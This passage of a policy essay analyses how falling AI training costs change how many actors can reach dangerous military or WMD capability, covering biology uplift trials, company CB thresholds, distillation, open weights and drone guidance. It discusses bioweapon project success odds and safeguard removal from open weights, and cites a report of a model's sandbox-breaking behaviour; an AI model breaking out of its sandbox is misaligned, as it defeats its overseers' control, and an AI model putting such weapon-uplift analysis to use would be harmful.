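Even a perfect design from an AI still has to be built. Gupta and Reddie address part of this problem when they discuss the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test of whether AI models have hazardous knowledge. They point out that a model can answer detailed questions about the ingredients of a chemical weapon without being able to work out how to make or deliver one, and they want tests of what models can do instead of what they know. But even the chemical test they propose would score designs on predicted toxicity,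 novelty and how feasible they are to make. Someone would still have to make the substance, store it and survive long enough to use it.

The importance of this objection depends on how the costs divide. Let A be the cost of the AI and M the cost of everything else, including materials, equipment and skilled hands:

total cost = A + M

Cheaper training reduces the cost of the AI (A) but not the cost of making the weapon (M). Suppose A falls from $100 million to $1 million. If the weapon needs $1 billion in factories, the total falls from $1.1 billion to $1.001 billion, a 9% drop, and hardly any new actors can afford it. If the weapon needs only $200,000 in equipment, the total falls from $100.2 million to $1.2 million, a drop of almost 99%. Choussat can therefore concede that his argument doesn't hold for nuclear weapons and still maintain it for others. He also expects AI to reduce M in some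 cases by finding designs that don't need materials that governments control.

Defenders of the absolute view can also reply that a weapon doesn't have to be easy to make to threaten civilisation if it is destructive enough. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people need a year to make a weapon. If the weapon is a single bulky nuclear bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive in a world where such projects were possible. If it is a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years. The practical difficulties are the same in both cases but make the world reasonably safe only in the first.

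So anyone who relies on this objection has to show that nearly all groups would fail, not just most of them, or that the worst they could achieve is limited. For any particular weapon, whether that is true depends more on laboratories and supply chains than on AI.

### Destroying is not conquering

Even a group that succeeded would not be militarily decisive in the strict sense, because killing a million people doesn't disarm a country's army or put anyone in charge of its ports and ministries. In Bostrom's hypothetical world where nuclear weapons are easy to make, none of the thousands of people able to destroy a city could win a war, and he defines devastation without reference to victory. For weapons like these, cheaper AI increases the number of actors who can do terrible harm but not the number who can defeat a major power.

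Bostrom describes another kind of technology that could produce a winner. If a state could track its enemy's missile submarines, for example, it might be able to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces in a first strike and face little retaliation. The capability needed for this could well be fixed, since the submarines might not get quieter while AI improves. But a state would need a large arsenal to carry out such a strike, so cheap AI would help only states that were already powerful.

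For everyone else, the power to destroy matters mainly because it can stop others from winning. A guest told Luisa Rodriguez in a podcast interview that the United States has an economy about 15 times the size of Russia's and much stronger conventional forces. Yet the United States can't force Russia to give way on its core interests, such as its territory or the survival of its government, without risking nuclear war. Russia can maintain this deterrent without the world's best missiles, as long as enough of them would get through.

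If cheap weapons gave similar power to many smaller states, the leader in AI could remain far ahead of them and still be unable to coerce them. Choussat imagines a desperate version of this in *AI and Cheap Weapons*, in which a rogue government that can't get more precise weapons builds an organism capable of wiping out most life on Earth, purely as a deterrent. States with such weapons couldn't conquer anyone, but they would deny the leader a decisive advantage over them.

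A weapon deters the leader, though, only if the leader knows it exists, believes its owner would use it, and cannot find and destroy it first. A terrorist group in hiding will struggle to make a credible threat without giving itself away. A small state can announce its weapon, but must then protect it from a leader whose AI may be much better at searching satellite images and intercepted messages. The state could build the weapon with AI years out of date and still need AI close to the frontier to keep it hidden.

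## How many actors each view implies as training gets cheaper

Let training become e times more efficient each year, so that a dollar next year buys as much training as e dollars buy now. (The letter e is an ordinary growth factor here, such as 3 or 6, and has nothing to do with the constant 2.718.) On the absolute view, an actor needs a fixed level of capability. If a model at that level costs K to train today, then after t years it costs

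K / e^t

This falling price is the access effect.

On the relative view, an actor has to keep within reach of the leader. Let B be the largest training budget in the world and b the budget of some other actor. After t years the leader's money does the work of B × e^t of today's dollars, and the other actor's money does the work of b × e^t. Suppose an actor counts if its training is worth at least a fraction r of the leader's. Then it needs

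b × e^t ≥ r × B × e^t

The factor e^t is on both sides, so it cancels and leaves b ≥ r × B. The actor needs the same share of the largest budget no matter how fast efficiency improves.

### An invented example

To use made-up figures, suppose the fixed capability costs $1 billion today, the largest budget is $3 billion and r is one third, so both thresholds start at $1 billion. Suppose also that five actors can spend that much, and that the number who can pay quadruples each time the required budget falls tenfold.

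| Years from now | Absolute threshold, e = 3 | Actors | Absolute threshold, e = 6 | Actors | Relative threshold | Actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 5 | $1 billion | 5 | $1 billion | 5 |
| 1 | $333 million | 10 | $167 million | 15 | $1 billion | 5 |
| 2 | $111 million | 19 | $28 million | 43 | $1 billion | 5 |
| 3 | $37 million | 36 | $4.6 million | 127 | $1 billion | 5 |

After three years, the number of actors implied by the two views differs by a factor of 7 if e is 3, and by a factor of 25 if e is 6.

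The absolute count also depends heavily on how many actors have medium-sized budgets. If each tenfold fall in price only doubled the number of actors who could afford training, the absolute threshold would admit about 13 actors after three years instead of 36, or 25 instead of 127. Nobody has a good list of the world's potential military AI budgets, so this part of the calculation is at least as uncertain as the estimate of e.

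The number of actors that meet the relative threshold changes only when budgets change. If the leader alone triples its spending to $9 billion, the threshold rises to $3 billion and only about three actors still meet it. If every actor triples its spending, the number stays at five.

### A shorter lag with the same gap

The cancellation works when the relative threshold is a share of the leader's training. It doesn't quite work when the threshold is a maximum lag. With constant budgets, a follower that has a fraction r of the leader's budget matches today's frontier once e^t × r = 1, which gives

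lag = ln(1/r) / ln(e)

A follower with a third of the leader's budget is one year behind if e is 3 and about seven months behind if e is 6. A nine-month threshold would include this follower only in the second case. Faster progress therefore adds some actors under a lag threshold, but only once, because the required share of the leader's budget then stays the same until e changes again.

The leader in this example always has three times as much effective training as the follower, so the shorter lag doesn't mean the follower is closer in capability. As in Kokotajlo's argument about faster progress, the same technological distance takes less time to cover.

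### What the measurements show

The values 3 and 6 come from published estimates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the results of many tests on a single scale to compare models with no test in common. Their estimates of efficiency gains are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives their figure as about 6× a year. A 2024 paper, which Ho also led, estimated about 3× a year for 2012 to 2023.

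The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, published a much higher estimate. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the models that reached a given level of capability with the least computation between 2023 and 2025. The slope implies that the computation needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. One commenter on the forum copy of the post found a fall of 16 to 26 times plausible for the computation needed to reach a benchmark score, but thought it overstated the underlying progress. Companies can train a model to do well on known tests, so the computation needed for a given score can fall faster than the computation needed for the skill being tested.

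Ho's own best guess is now 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 50×. He gives it in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The published estimates he collects there have error bars that run from 1.1× to 300×, and he admits that his own guess might change from day to day. After three years, a $1 billion capability would cost $125 million at 2× a year and $8,000 at 50×. The first price would interest governments and large companies, while almost anyone could pay the second. On the relative view, with budgets fixed, the number of actors would be five at either rate.

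These gains come from better software and data, and cheaper chips add to them. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that computation per dollar grows about 1.5× a year. Combined with a 6× software gain, that makes e equal to 9 for an actor that pays in dollars, and the absolute count in the invented example would be about 260.

*From AGI to ASI* estimates that investment in AI hardware has also grown quickly, by roughly 2.5× a year over the past decade. If only the leader in the example increased its spending at that rate for three years, the relative threshold would reach $15.6 billion and the leader would probably be alone above it. Among real companies, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), so neither would come near one third of the largest budget.

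The lag formula fits this evidence reasonably well. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's budget, both budgets grow 2.5× a year, and software and chips improve 6× and 1.5× a year, then effective training compute grows 22.5× a year. The follower's lag is ln(10)/ln(22.5) years, or about nine months. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The match is encouraging, but the inputs are too uncertain for it to confirm the model.

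Open-weight models follow even more closely on the usual measure. From January to May 2026, the best of them were on average four months behind the closed frontier on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the four-month figure seems to understate the lag.

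One reason is that Epoch AI treats an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the average lag grows to six months. The true gap may be larger still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests that their developers couldn't prepare for, and companies don't always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although some of the open models' private test scores may be too low because outside firms ran the models poorly.

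Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, lists longer lags for open models on particular skills, such as about seven months on reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months on cyber tasks. The average lag from January 2023 to October 2025 was only three months and about 7 points, so there is no sign yet that open models are closing in.

### A forecast that counts models

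Nobody seems to have published a forecast of how many actors each threshold would admit. The closest is *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which forecasts how many models would pass two kinds of legal threshold. The first kind is a fixed number of training operations, set at 10^25 in the EU AI Act and 10^26 in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models exceeded the lower threshold and two exceeded the higher one. Kumar and Manning expect 103 to 306 models above the lower threshold and 45 to 148 above the higher one by the end of 2028.

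They then tried a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year will meet it from 2025 to 2028, with hardly any trend.

This result supports the calculation above less strongly than it appears to, because some of it comes from the method. Kumar and Manning assume that developers will keep dividing their computation between large and small models much as they did from 2017 to 2023, with sizes measured relative to the largest model. That assumption leads almost directly to a roughly steady number of models near the top. Their fixed limits also count computing operations, so the forecast includes growth from more and better chips but not from software progress. Models would pass a fixed limit on capability faster.

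Under their method, the relative count depends on how concentrated computing power is. If the largest training run uses half of all the computation that goes into training in a year, at most two developers can work at that scale. If it uses 5%, at most twenty can. Governments can affect this concentration through export controls, subsidies and competition law.

### Secret methods and the advantage of size

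The factor e cancels only if it is the same for every actor. Suppose the leader keeps some methods secret, so its efficiency improves sixfold a year while everyone else's improves fivefold. The relative threshold then rises by 20% a year. In the invented example, it reaches $1.73 billion after three years, and three or four actors meet it instead of five.

Differences between developers seem to matter least for frontier models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, 2026) attributes 80% to 90% of these models' performance to the amount of computation behind them. Among smaller models, some developers need up to 61 times less computation than others for the same result. A military with a modest budget might therefore gain more from hiring the right people than from several years of general progress.

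Secrets also leak. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Epoch AI mentions both cases but doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Even a company that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep working meanwhile. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those who publish.

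Actors able to do larger training runs may keep an advantage even if their methods leak, because some methods save proportionally more computation at larger scale. In one experiment that Ho describes, switching from an older design to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computation by a factor of 6.3 in a very small run and 26 in a run thirty times larger. Josephson (2025) reports a similar pattern in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*. His team saved a factor of 3.5 on a small model by combining three improvements that work at any size, while published estimates for methods that need scale are factors of 10 to 50 or more. Josephson thinks the methods that need scale account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. Both experiments used models far smaller than those at the frontier, so the exact figures may not carry over.

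If the pattern holds, followers are worse off on both views. The leader's e is larger than the follower's, so the relative threshold rises. The absolute threshold also falls more slowly than K / e^t, because the savings are smaller for smaller training runs. The example's estimate of 127 actors would therefore be too high.

### When more money stops helping

Diminishing returns work in the other direction. Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that a developer with a tiny fixed budget will eventually come close to one whose budget keeps growing. In their model, as described in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's research brief *AI* (2026), two developers start with $1,000 each. One raises its budget 3.6-fold every year, and the "meek" one never raises it. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms.

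A simplified version shows why the gap first grows and then shrinks. A language model's error on test data falls with effective computation C roughly as

error = minimum + a × C^(−α)

where a and α are constants and the minimum is error that no amount of training removes. The brief assumes that computing power doubles about every two years and that better algorithms double its effect about every eight months. Together these multiply the meek developer's effective computation by 4 a year. The other developer's grows by 4 × 3.6, or 14.4. As a share of the removable error that both models start with, the gap after t years is

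4^(−αt) − 14.4^(−αt)

With an illustrative α of 0.15, the gap grows to 24% after about three and a half years, then falls to 11% by year ten and 1.5% by year twenty. In year ten, the first developer spends $366 million and the meek one still spends $1,000.

On these assumptions, more and more actors would meet a relative threshold that required a model's error to be close to the leader's, much as they would meet an absolute threshold. The fall in training costs would still cancel out when budgets are compared, but a fixed share of the leader's budget would no longer correspond to a fixed gap in performance.

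A small gap in error may still matter a great deal in a zero-sum contest. The researchers make an exception for adversarial settings such as competitive games, where a player with ever more computation may keep extending its lead, at least until both sides play almost perfectly. They are also unsure whether their model holds for AI that learns from synthetic data and acquires skills no human has. Recent lags can't settle the question, because their model also predicts a gap that holds steady or widens a little in the early years.

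### Getting a model without paying to train it

The calculation so far assumes that every actor trains its own model. If a company publishes a model's parameters, or a thief spreads them, the absolute count can suddenly rise from the few actors who could have trained the model to everyone who can run it. The hardware needed to run a model is often cheap. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

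Open weights can also raise the number of actors who qualify under the relative view, if the threshold allows enough lag. If the best open model is six months behind the frontier, a three-month threshold excludes actors who only download that model, but a nine-month threshold includes every actor with enough hardware to run it. So anyone who thinks only a few actors qualify has to believe either that a lead of less than about six months decides wars, or that most actors who download the model lack something else they need to fight with it, such as enough chips to run it at scale.

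Distillation, training a cheaper model on the outputs of a more capable one, reduces the cost of training but doesn't eliminate it. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) argues that distillation directly threatens American military power, because the military's most advanced systems depend on frontier models from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and Chinese companies can imitate those models without breaking into anything. Elbaum reports that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a popular leaderboard shrank from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%.

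Elbaum's most striking example leaves out most of the cost of building the model. He says that Stanford researchers reproduced the behaviour of Meta's Llama for $600, compared with $82,000 to train Llama itself. The $600 covered only the last step, because the Stanford team built its model, Alpaca, on Llama's own parameters.

Epoch AI's more careful estimate is that distillation reduces the computation needed for a broad set of skills several-fold, but probably less than tenfold. The reduction can be much larger for a narrow skill, which matters because militaries may need only a few skills. Smaller copies also perform much worse. The Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

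In the invented example, a threefold saving from distillation would cut the budget a follower needs from $1 billion to $333 million, and about ten actors would meet the relative threshold instead of five. The saving doesn't compound as e does, because distilling the leader's next model only keeps the follower the same distance behind. Distillation also works only while the leader sells access to its best models, and a leader worried enough about imitation could stop selling it.

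### Which count a policy should aim at

A government that wants to control dangerous AI has to decide which of these counts to base its rules on. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that as training gets cheaper, rules that apply above a fixed level of capability cover more and more small actors. They might one day cover individual citizens, which the paper calls impractical and undesirable. The problem had already begun by 2024. Four years after OpenAI released GPT-3, 29 organisations had trained models with more computation than GPT-3 used, by one count the paper cites.

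Rules that apply only near the frontier may stay workable for longer, because they cover only a handful of developers. But they stop covering each capability as the frontier moves past it, however dangerous it still is. Bernardi and colleagues accept that these rules aren't enough and want societies to adapt as well. For an attack on infrastructure, this could mean detecting intrusions earlier, using AI to defend systems, and keeping spare capacity so that operators can restore service quickly.

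The same choice comes up when a company decides whether to publish a model. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) separates two quantities that people often conflate when arguing about openness. The "capability moat" is the difference between what privileged and poorer actors can do. Aggregate capability is the total that everyone has. Publishing a model can shrink the moat while raising aggregate capability.

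Commey's model makes this concrete. If a company withholds a model, other actors look for a substitute, perhaps by stealing it, distilling it or using a foreign release. An actor that finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year has one by time t with probability

1 − exp(−λt)

Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After one year, 61% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute, a gap of about 11 percentage points. If the company published the model instead, both figures would rise to 100%, a gain of 39 points for the adversaries and 50 for the defenders. Opportunists who had no other way to get such a model would gain nearly the full 100 points.

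Someone who takes the relative view would look mainly at the moat, and might conclude that publishing does little harm because the strongest rivals would soon have had the capability anyway. On the absolute view, the opportunists matter most because they are the new actors above the fixed threshold. Commey doesn't claim to know which policy is best. Keeping the model under control came out best in 18% of the 2,048 combinations of assumptions he tested, but that share ranged from 8% to 32% when he narrowed or widened the assumptions.

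As a compromise between publishing and withholding, Elbaum wants the Pentagon to have exclusive use of new frontier models for a while before the public gets them. Commey's formula gives the chance that users with early access deploy a model before its public release and before adversaries find a substitute. With his baseline rates, the chance is about 42% for a three-month head start and 70% for a full year. If those users take an average of two years to deploy the model and adversaries take three months to find a substitute, the chance is 11% for a full year, and even an unlimited head start would barely raise it.

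## Weapons of mass destruction

Weapons of mass destruction should fit an absolute threshold better than any other weapons. A nerve agent or a nuclear explosion kills people however good their government's AI is. A group would need AI good enough to help it make one working weapon, and it would still have that weapon after the leader in AI built a better model.

The leader could use its better AI for defence, but Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may still greatly favour the attacker. Better AI speeds up vaccine design much more than it speeds up human trials and production. For example, researchers at the University of Cambridge used AI to design a bird flu vaccine that covers many variants at once. According to The News International's *Study reveals AI bird flu vaccine beats stockpiled jab*, every animal that received it survived exposure to a mix of variants, while the vaccine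 that many governments stockpile saved only about half. A broad vaccine like this would be very valuable if it existed before an attack, but it still has to go through human trials and into production.

So the victim's AI makes little difference. It is less clear how much the attacker's AI matters, because that depends on how much of the work AI can do in making a weapon.

### What AI advice leaves undone

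AI would do very little to help a state acquire nuclear weapons, because fissile material is much harder to obtain than a design. In 1964 Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public information, and within about three years they had a credible design. Libya bought enrichment equipment and a weapon design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but it still had no bomb when it gave up its program in 2003. AI might help a state run an enrichment plant with fewer mistakes, but it won't make the plant cheap or easy to hide.

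Chemical weapons require less capability than biological weapons. However, a chemical doesn't spread from one victim to the next, so the harm depends on how much a group can make and deliver. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had built its own chemical plant, but its nerve gas attack on crowded Tokyo subway trains killed just over a dozen people.

AI could matter most for biological weapons, where skill is a larger part of the difficulty. Even there, Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, argues that AI mainly helps with research and planning. A group would still need materials, a laboratory and practised hands, and would then have to test the weapon and deliver it. Olvera imagines a project of seven steps that must all succeed, each with a 50% chance:

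0.5^7 = 0.8%

Help with a few of these steps, on this argument, would leave an unskilled group with almost no chance.

The calculation is a good reason not to equate having a plan with having a weapon, but it assumes one attempt at each step. A group that could try each step three times would pass it with probability 1 − 0.5^3, or 87.5%, and complete all seven 39% of the time. Repetition helps only if the group can tell that something has failed and roughly why. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes this troubleshooting as an essential skill that nobody can learn from a textbook alone, and says language models are helping with it. AI might therefore improve the overall odds more than the number of steps it can perform would suggest.

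People also disagree about how hard the manual work is. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly under a mentor. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that this lumps together two kinds of skill. They say a beginner can learn routine laboratory techniques in weeks or months, as many school students do, while expert judgement takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier but think the simplest kinds of misuse don't require it. Outsiders can't easily check that claim because the details shouldn't be published.

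### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a real laboratory. They worked alone, without instructions, on tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

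The main outcome was finishing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so.

Other results looked better for AI. The people who had it tended to get further through each task, and 68.8% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

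Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a difference on the main outcome is therefore weak evidence that AI didn't help, and somewhat better evidence that it didn't help enormously.

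A small effect per task could still add up. In a toy calculation, if AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 on three of Olvera's seven steps, the whole project's chance would rise from 0.8% to 2.2%. The effect is uncertain enough that the project's chance could instead fall to 0.3%, using the low end of the interval, or reach about 6%, using the high end.

The trial also supports both sides of the argument about manual skill. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which fits Jia and colleagues' view of routine techniques. But hardly anyone completed the whole sequence, as Olvera would expect, even though the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and didn't require participants to test or deliver anything.

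The models helped surprisingly little, given how well they do in written tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But a novice using a model has to ask the right question and notice a wrong answer. Hindustan Times reports that on the same kind of test, novices using AI scored 28%, while recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. In the laboratory, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

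### What has changed since 2025

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier AI. The study used models from mid-2025, and participants had access to GPT-5 only in the last weeks.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give a more specific reason for caution. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they re-examined the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks for one of the tasks. The original analysis suggested that 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials had chosen correctly, so most of the later failures seemed to come from a lack of manual skill. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. The models had often given wrong advice at this stage, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

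Twelve of those 29 people succeeded, or 41%. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as actually did. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who got the plan right may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Also, a model that now answers correctly has not yet helped a novice complete the task.

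Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a later, small trial of whether the company's new model, Beam, would help novices plan a biological weapon more than Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but its sample was small and had one large outlier, so it can't support so firm a conclusion. The trial was done only on paper, though the company is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

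AI could also avoid the need for manual skill by directing automated equipment. However, Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project, bought materials for one or run unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous biological agent.

### The bars that AI companies have set

AI companies can't wait for perfect trials, so they have written their own thresholds. *CB Threat Models* summarises Anthropic's two. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and then deploy, known chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons and is much harder to reach.

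Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic had reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5, and its *Transparency Hub* puts Claude Sonnet 5.5 at CB-1 too. Anthropic judges that its most capable model, Mythos 5.2, also falls short of CB-2.

OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what tools available in 2021 provided, in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI first applied the level in July 2025, to ChatGPT Agent, and applied it to GPT-5 a month later. It did so as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent had reached the level.

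"High" is an absolute threshold because it is defined by comparison with 2021, so nothing released later can raise the standard. Reflection's comparison with Kimi K3 is relative, which makes sense for deciding whether one more release adds to the danger. But if every developer measured its model against the best one already available, the baseline would rise with each release. Capabilities could then pass a dangerous level through many small increases without any single model failing the test.

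A threshold defined in absolute terms can also change. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to cover models that could help moderately resourced teams backed by experts. It now requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold seems harder to meet.

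CB-2 also has no numerical threshold. To test Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave expert teams two demanding research exercises as stand-ins for weapons work. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model belongs below CB-2 but asks what score would have put it above. The question matters because, if nobody knows in advance which result would count, a threshold defined in absolute terms can still depend on the judgement of whoever reads the results.

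A model that crosses one of these thresholds doesn't immediately increase the number of dangerous actors, because its developer can restrict access. Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two versions, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the widely available one, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks. Organisations have to apply for the other. These controls last only while the developer keeps the model's weights private. Once open-weight models reach the same level, anyone can run a copy and try to remove its safeguards, so how far open models lag behind matters more here than when Anthropic or OpenAI crossed the threshold.

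That lag may be a poor guide in biology. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* points out that fairly small models trained on biological data can do some design work that would seem to require a frontier system. These models don't need a leading company's computing budget, and rules that apply only to the largest training runs would not cover them.

### Destruction without victory

The major powers have always been able to hire biologists and chemists, so cheap AI adds little to the weapons they can make. It would mostly increase the number of small groups that can make such weapons. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* observes that people who want to commit mass murder rarely have the expertise and resources to do it with biological weapons, and that AI could help them make up for what they lack. But even if a small group caused an epidemic, it still couldn't conquer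 anyone.

A small group with some training may be the more likely danger. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). That wording does not establish what the scientists intended. But such scientists already have much of the manual skill that Hong and colleagues' novices lacked, so the same improvement in AI advice could help them more.

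A state would also struggle to win a war with a contagious disease, because the disease could spread to its own people. The attacker would first need to protect its population with a vaccine that its enemy lacked, which would require a lead in biology and a mass vaccination programme that nobody noticed. Even the most promising case for a decisive biological weapon therefore depends on a relative advantage. Nuclear retaliation would probably still prevent the attack from being decisive, since the disease would take days or weeks to work and the victim's surviving nuclear forces could respond in that time.

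Chemical weapons briefly gave Germany an advantage in the First World War, but it was not decisive. In April 1915, Germany released chlorine at Ypres and broke open part of the Allied line, but it didn't have the reserves to exploit the gap. By the autumn, both sides had gas and masks.

The absolute view is right that weapons of mass destruction have a fixed threshold for causing enormous harm, but none of them gives a newcomer the ability to disarm a nuclear power. Nuclear weapons come closest to being decisive, because a few of them can deter a much stronger state. However, deterrence only lets the newcomer deny that state its aims, and nuclear weapons are the ones AI does least to help a newcomer get.

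### Experiments that would narrow the uncertainty

The obvious next step is to repeat Hong and colleagues' trial with 2026 models and more people. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, then by the standard formula a trial needs about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. If completion stayed below 10% even with models that gave correct advice, manual skill would appear to be a strong barrier. If it rose to 30% or 40%, safety would depend much more on controlling materials, for instance through the new American rules on ordering synthetic DNA that Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* listed in November 2026.

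A second trial should use trained biologists, since a study of novices can't show how much AI helps people who already have laboratory skills. Researchers could also use harmless stand-ins to test whether AI helps people set up a laboratory or find suppliers. They can't ethically test weapon delivery, so some uncertainty will remain whatever the results.

A single trial would have to compare several generations of AI to separate the two views. One group could use the newest frontier model, another an open-weight model from a year earlier, and a third only the internet. If the older model helped nearly as much as the newest, the task would have a performance ceiling, and the help would already be available to anyone with the hardware. If only the newest model helped, few actors would have that help for now, and governments would have roughly as long to prepare as open-weight models take to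 catch up.

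## Autonomous drones and swarms

Researchers can study how AI affects drone warfare in the war between Russia and Ukraine, whereas they have to guess how much it would help someone build a biological weapon, because hardly anyone has tried. Russia and Ukraine have used drones against each other since 2022 and have added more AI as the fighting went on. The public evidence is incomplete because neither army publishes its failures.

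A drone has a harder job than a nerve agent because it has to get past people trying to stop it. Whoever achieves drone autonomy gains lasting power if the same software keeps working for years, but if the enemy learns to defeat it within months, each side has to keep improving just to maintain its position. Which of these happens may depend on what the drone has to do by itself: steer into a target that a person has chosen, find the target, or work with other drones.

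### Steering the last stretch

Many of Ukraine's attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. Their weak point is the radio link, which hills block and jammers drown out. According to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington, Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres. The pilot therefore tends to lose control just before the drone hits.

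Automated guidance lets a drone reach its target despite jamming. The pilot selects the target from further away, the drone's computer locks on to it, and the drone flies the rest of the way without radio. The computer only has to track one object between video frames and steer towards it, so a small AI model is enough. Gupta and Reddie report that the models on Ukrainian drones have millions of parameters, about a thousandth as many as the smallest language models. They run on chips roughly 14 times less powerful than a leading data-centre chip.

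A frontier language model wouldn't fit on a cheap drone, and a jammed drone can't consult one over the radio. Frontier models may still help engineers write the software, but a drone can use only as much AI as its onboard chip can run. Even the richest army faces this limit if it wants drones it can afford to lose by the thousand.

Russia and Ukraine have both fielded drones with automated guidance. Russia has added autonomous targeting to its Lancet attack drone, according to *Mutually automated destruction* (2026), a New York Times report in The Indian Express. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, estimated that Ukraine wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance (Breaking Defense, 2025).

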